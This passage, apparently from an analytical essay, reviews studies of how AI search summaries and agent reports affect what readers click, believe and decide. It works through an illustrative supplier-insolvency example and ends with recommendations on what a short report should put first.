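s_beginning > s_middle + 0.05,

where s is the cosine similarity. This was true of 5.94% of summaries on average. The measure doesn't count summaries that were closer to the middle by the same margin, so some of the 5.94% may be ordinary variation. Writers also often put their main point first, and a good summary would then resemble the opening. On average, the summaries were only slightly more similar to the beginning than to the middle.

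One remedy gave each third of the text an equal share of the summary. For Llama-3-8B on the Amazon reviews, this made summaries more similar to the original overall, but the share of summaries counted as biased towards the beginning rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. Making a model choose fewer negative words reduced changes of framing from 14.5% to 13.6% but raised the bias towards the beginning to 18.4%. Alessa and colleagues did not test whether any of these changes affected readers.

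Their models, which include GPT-3.5-turbo, are far behind current ones. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) had two slightly newer models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, each summarise the top five results for ten social science searches. Three raters judged five of GPT-4o mini's summaries and two of Llama's to be fully correct. Two of GPT-4o mini's summaries left out at least one of the five results. Ten searches are too few for a reliable error rate, and current models may do better. But a missing result can matter more to a decision than a change of tone, because a manager may notice that a summary sounds too cheerful but can't tell from the summary that a filing was left out.

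### How often people open the sources

People rarely click on the sources of an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

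The two groups of searches differed to begin with. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a company's name probably wants its website, while someone who asks a question may want only the answer. The page the researchers retrieved in April may also have differed from the one the person saw in March. According to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*, Google objected to the study's "flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and said it had seen no significant drop in total web traffic. But total traffic could stay level if people clicked less per search and searched more.

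Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, controlling for the length and form of each search and for differences between people. The gaps remained, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish that summaries caused them, because the summaries weren't assigned at random.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly assigned 1,065 people in the United States to three groups, who used a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one group the extension changed nothing, and for another it removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. The third group used Google's conversational search, but many of its members dropped out. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked through to other websites 0.38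 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose summary was removed. The share of these searches without any such click was 72% with the summary and 54% without. On searches that didn't trigger a summary, the first two groups behaved much the same.

Nearly all the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, which reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. When the summary appeared lower down, clicks barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. Google chooses the position, so the searches with a lower summary may also have differed in kind. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the overall reduction in clicks at 39.8% and report that links inside the summaries received only about 8% of all clicks.

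The experiment answers the main objection to Pew's comparison, although its participants were desktop users recruited through an online research platform. We can learn little about the effect of AI summaries from the overall share of searches that end without a click, because in Pew's data most visits to pages without a summary didn't lead to a click on a result either. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a website.

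Reading a summary without opening its sources is often reasonable, since many searches have low stakes. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, removing the summaries did not change how satisfied people were with their searches. But satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a summary left something out, because people can't be dissatisfied with the omission of a fact they never learned.

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the risk because it reports a trial with known answers. The researchers gave 261 people a search engine and asked each of them one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain. One group saw ordinary results. A second group also saw an AI overview, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer when someone searched for the answer directly. In the first group, 65.9% answered correctly and 85.2% opened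 at least one result, compared with 43.2% and 64.2% in the second. A third group also had a chat assistant. Across all three groups, 62.0% of people who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40.0% of those who opened none. Part of that difference may arise because careful people are probably more likely both to open results and to answer correctly.

### What people see first

A summary has more influence on people who haven't yet seen the material it summarises. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed this in *First Impressions*, which reports a preregistered experiment with 278 people. Participants imagined buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, they read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.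 The researchers had edited Amazon's summaries to create a positive and a negative version of each, covering the same features.

The table shows how far a summary moved people's attitudes toward its position. The values are calculated from the researchers' statistical model for someone whose initial rating was average.

| Summary | Seen before the reviews (points) | Seen after the reviews (points) |
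|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the reviews and the summary conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. Wang and colleagues conclude that whatever people see first anchors their judgment and that only reviews can shift it afterwards.

A summary of reviews contains less new information for someone who has just read some of them, so it's partly reasonable that the summary had less effect when it came second. It wasn't entirely redundant, because participants had read only four reviews. But the experiment is better evidence that summaries most influence people who haven't seen the sources than that whatever comes first has a general advantage. People reading an agent's report usually haven't seen its sources either.

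The large effect of negative summaries may also be due to the seller's description that participants had just read. It probably left them with a favourable view, and a high rating on a five-point scale has more room to fall than to rise.

Participants tended to underestimate the summaries. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it had moved their ratings more in about 27–28%. Helpfulness and influence aren't quite the same thing, and the comparison wasn't planned in advance. Still, many of these participants were already sceptical of AI (one wrote, "I listen to people over AI"), and a general warning to be sceptical may not help much if people don't notice that a summary has influenced them.

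Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested summaries of debated health issues with 2,004 US adults. Each person saw an imitation page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Some pages had a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw no summary. The next table shows how many points the summaries moved people, on six-point scales, towards the side presented.

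| Measure | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to act, such as drinking raw milk | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| View of a related policy | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The benefit summaries had smaller effects on intentions and policy views, and neither was statistically significant. The effects on attitudes were about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but notable for a single short text. Placing the summary at the top instead of the middle moved attitudes by a further 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms, but only the difference for harms was significant on its own. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views.

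The summaries contained only information already in the search results, so people had the same facts in front of them with or without a summary. The summaries influenced people by selecting some of those facts, repeating them and making them prominent. In the terms used for agents, the summaries changed the salience of the evidence but not its availability.

Xu and colleagues deliberately made their summaries one-sided, while real ones are often more balanced. Participants couldn't click on the results, which had invented web addresses. They answered the questions straight after seeing the results, so the experiment can't show how long the effects last. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in how persuasive summaries of benefits and harms were. That fits the idea that the seller's descriptions in Wang and colleagues' study left shoppers' ratings with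 more room to fall, since this experiment had no such descriptions.

### From the court register to the decision

A reader's selection comes on top of the agent's. For the insolvency filing to affect the renewal, the agent has to find it, open it and mention it, and the manager then has to notice it. The probability that all four happen is

P(found) × P(opened | found) × P(mentioned | opened) × P(noticed | mentioned).

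Suppose the four probabilities are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These numbers are purely illustrative. Each stage works more often than not, or at least half the time, but the filing reaches the decision with a probability of only

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168.

The following table shows what would happen to the filing in 100 such runs.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never finds the filing | 20 |
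| The agent finds it but doesn't open it | 24 |
| The agent opens it but doesn't mention it | 22 |
| The agent mentions it, but the manager doesn't notice | 17 |
| The filing reaches the decision | 17 |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each is conditional on the stages before it. The 0.7 has to be the share of runs in which the agent opened the filing, counting only runs in which it found the filing. The agent opened it in 56% of all runs, but using that figure would count the failures to find it twice. For the same reason, one can't multiply figures for different stages taken from different studies, because the documents that agents found in one study may be easier or harder to notice than those that readers saw in another.

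The agent's preferences and the manager's can also compound each other. Suppose the manager notices 90% of what appears in the opening paragraph and 10% of what appears at the end. The average of 0.5 then assumes that the agent puts the filing in each place equally often. But an agent that arranges its report by search rank, or by the number of sources for each point, would lead with the fifty reviews and leave the single filing until the end. If it put the filing first in only 10% of the reports that mentioned it, the manager would notice it in

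0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

of those reports, and the overall probability would fall from 0.168 to about 0.06. If the agent always put the filing first, it would rise to about 0.30. The agent would have done the same research in both cases.

The manager's own knowledge can work in the other direction. A manager who has heard that the supplier pays its drivers late may ask about solvency whatever the report says. Suppose the manager would check the court register in 30% of the runs in which the report fails to bring the filing to their attention. The filing would then reach the decision with a probability of

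0.168 + 0.832 × 0.3 = 0.42.

The manager's own check helps because it doesn't depend on the agent's search, but this benefit shrinks if the report makes the manager less likely to check. If a confident recommendation lowers the chance of checking the register from 30% to 10%, the total chance of discovering the insolvency falls to 25%. A manager with no agent who checked the register 30% of the time would discover it more often. So an agent can make a company less likely to discover an insolvency, even though it sometimes reports one.

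These numbers are also invented, but the experiments support the mechanism. In Agarwal and Sen's trial, people clicked less when Google showed a summary, and in Bink and colleagues' trial, fewer people opened any results when an AI overview was added. Evidence that knowledge protects readers is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people who were more familiar with an issue were less swayed by summaries of its benefits, but familiarity had no clear effect on how much summaries of its harms swayed them. Familiarity didn't predict correct answers in Bink and colleagues' trial either, though few participants knew much about the medical questions.

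### Why accurate citations don't reveal omissions

A citation lets the manager check whether a source supports a statement. It can't show whether the agent left out another source. Two measures make the difference clear:

accuracy = supported statements / all statements in the report,

coverage = decisive facts in the report / all decisive facts.

A report can cite twenty statements about customer satisfaction correctly and still omit the only decisive fact, an insolvency filing. Its accuracy is then 20/20, but its coverage of decisive facts is 0/1. A manager who opened all twenty links would find that each one supported the report, and might trust the report more as a result.

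An omission can even make a report seem more complete. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had enough information for 89.3% of products when the summary and the reviews agreed, and for 80.6% when they conflicted. Conflict made them want more evidence, so an agent that leaves out the one unfavourable document removes the conflict that would have been the manager's main reason to look further.

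Checking elsewhere helps only if the manager looks for a different kind of evidence. In Bink and colleagues' trial, search snippets that gave only a "yes" answer to a medical question were about twice as common as those that gave only a "no", but 96.9% of people's first clicks on either kind went to a "yes". Some of the "yes" pages may have ranked higher. On melatonin and jet lag, where the correct answer was "yes", 89.4% of people were right, compared with 41.7% and 32.6% on the other two questions, where the correct answer was "no". A manager who responds to a favourable report by searching for more reviews of the supplier could make the same mistake.

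### Whether summaries and assistants help

Without a summary, a busy manager might read only three reviews, so it is seldom fair to compare using a summary with reading everything. A summary can help people decide what deserves a closer look. Schott and colleagues tested this by having 30 social scientists and social science students look for research for up to ten minutes, once with an AI summary of the top five results and once without.

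With the summary, average workload fell from 28.9 to 23.7 on a 100-point scale. Satisfaction rose from 4.90 to 5.37 out of 7, and confidence in choosing which results to explore rose from 5.13 to 5.43. None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants did report lower mental demand (p = 0.04), but the researchers treated that result as exploratory and didn't correct it for the number of comparisons. Half the participants preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the one without and seven had no preference.

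These results are encouraging but weak, and they reflect how the search felt more than what people found. Academic searchers also differ from most readers of an agent's report because they are looking for documents to read. They used the summary more as a guide to the sources than as a replacement for them, opening an average of 3.83 results with it and 4.67 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

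Another approach is to help readers judge the evidence themselves. The third group in Bink and colleagues' trial saw the same misleading overview as the second, but also had a chat assistant. The assistant didn't give answers. It asked people how they would check a source and suggested techniques such as looking up who published it. In this group, 52.2% answered the medical question correctly, compared with 43.2% of those with only the overview and 65.9% of those with ordinary results. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the nine-point gain over the overview alone could easily be chance.

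Nearly everyone in the group used the assistant, and some found that it made them think. But conversations lasted about three minutes on average, and only 42.4% of the group opened any search result, even fewer than in the group with the overview alone. Several participants just wanted an answer, and one complained, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". The advice to check sources seems to have used up some of the time participants had for checking them, because an assistant that adds work takes up the same limited attention that caused the problem.

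### What a short report should put first

Since readers may not get far, the opening lines should contain what is most likely to change the decision. The participants in Schott and colleagues' study could see only the first four lines of each summary unless they expanded it, and on average they did so about once per search task. For the supplier, a good opening might be:

> I recommend not renewing yet, because the court register lists an insolvency filing against the supplier under its registered name. It is unclear whether the proceedings are still open. The supplier's customer reviews, about fifty in total, are mostly favourable, though. The search did not cover the supplier's accounts or foreign court registers.

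The agent begins with the recommendation and the decisive fact, then gives the strongest evidence against the recommendation and the main gaps in the search.

The agent can find the decisive fact by asking, for each piece of evidence, whether the recommendation would change if that item were false. The filing passes this test. No single review does, but similar items such as the reviews also need to be tested as a group. The test works only on evidence the agent has read, so it can't make up for a poor search.

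The line about gaps helps when the agent never found the filing. The report could still begin: "Renew if the supplier is solvent. The search did not cover the court register." The manager then knows what to check and why. In the illustrative figures, the agent failed to find or open the filing in 44 of 100 runs. If the line prompted the manager to check the register in half of those, the manager would know about the filing when deciding in 39 runs instead of 17. Putting the filing in the first paragraph whenever the agent mentioned it would raise the total to about 52.

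Software should help write this line, because agents are unreliable when they say they have searched enough. The log of a run doesn't show what nobody thought to look for, but a company can keep a short checklist for each type of decision. For supplier contracts, it might include the court register, recent accounts and any pending lawsuits. The software can compare the checklist with the log and list any missing items.

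This design has its own risks. Wang and colleagues found that negative summaries had by far the most influence when people saw them first, so a manager might reject a sound supplier over an old filing that a court has since closed. The opening should therefore give the filing's current status, or say that it is unknown. Unfavourable evidence that couldn't change the decision belongs further down, or the report will create doubt about questions that the evidence has settled. Readers would also soon learn to skip a long list of everything the agent didn't search, so the opening should name only gaps that could change the recommendation.

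An experiment could test the report design by giving managers five minutes to decide on a contract. Half would get a report that opens with the reviews, and half would get the same facts with the insolvency filing and the gaps first. In some cases the insolvency proceedings would still be open, and in others a court would have closed them. A good report design would lead more managers to decline the contract when the proceedings are open, without leading more to decline it when they are closed.
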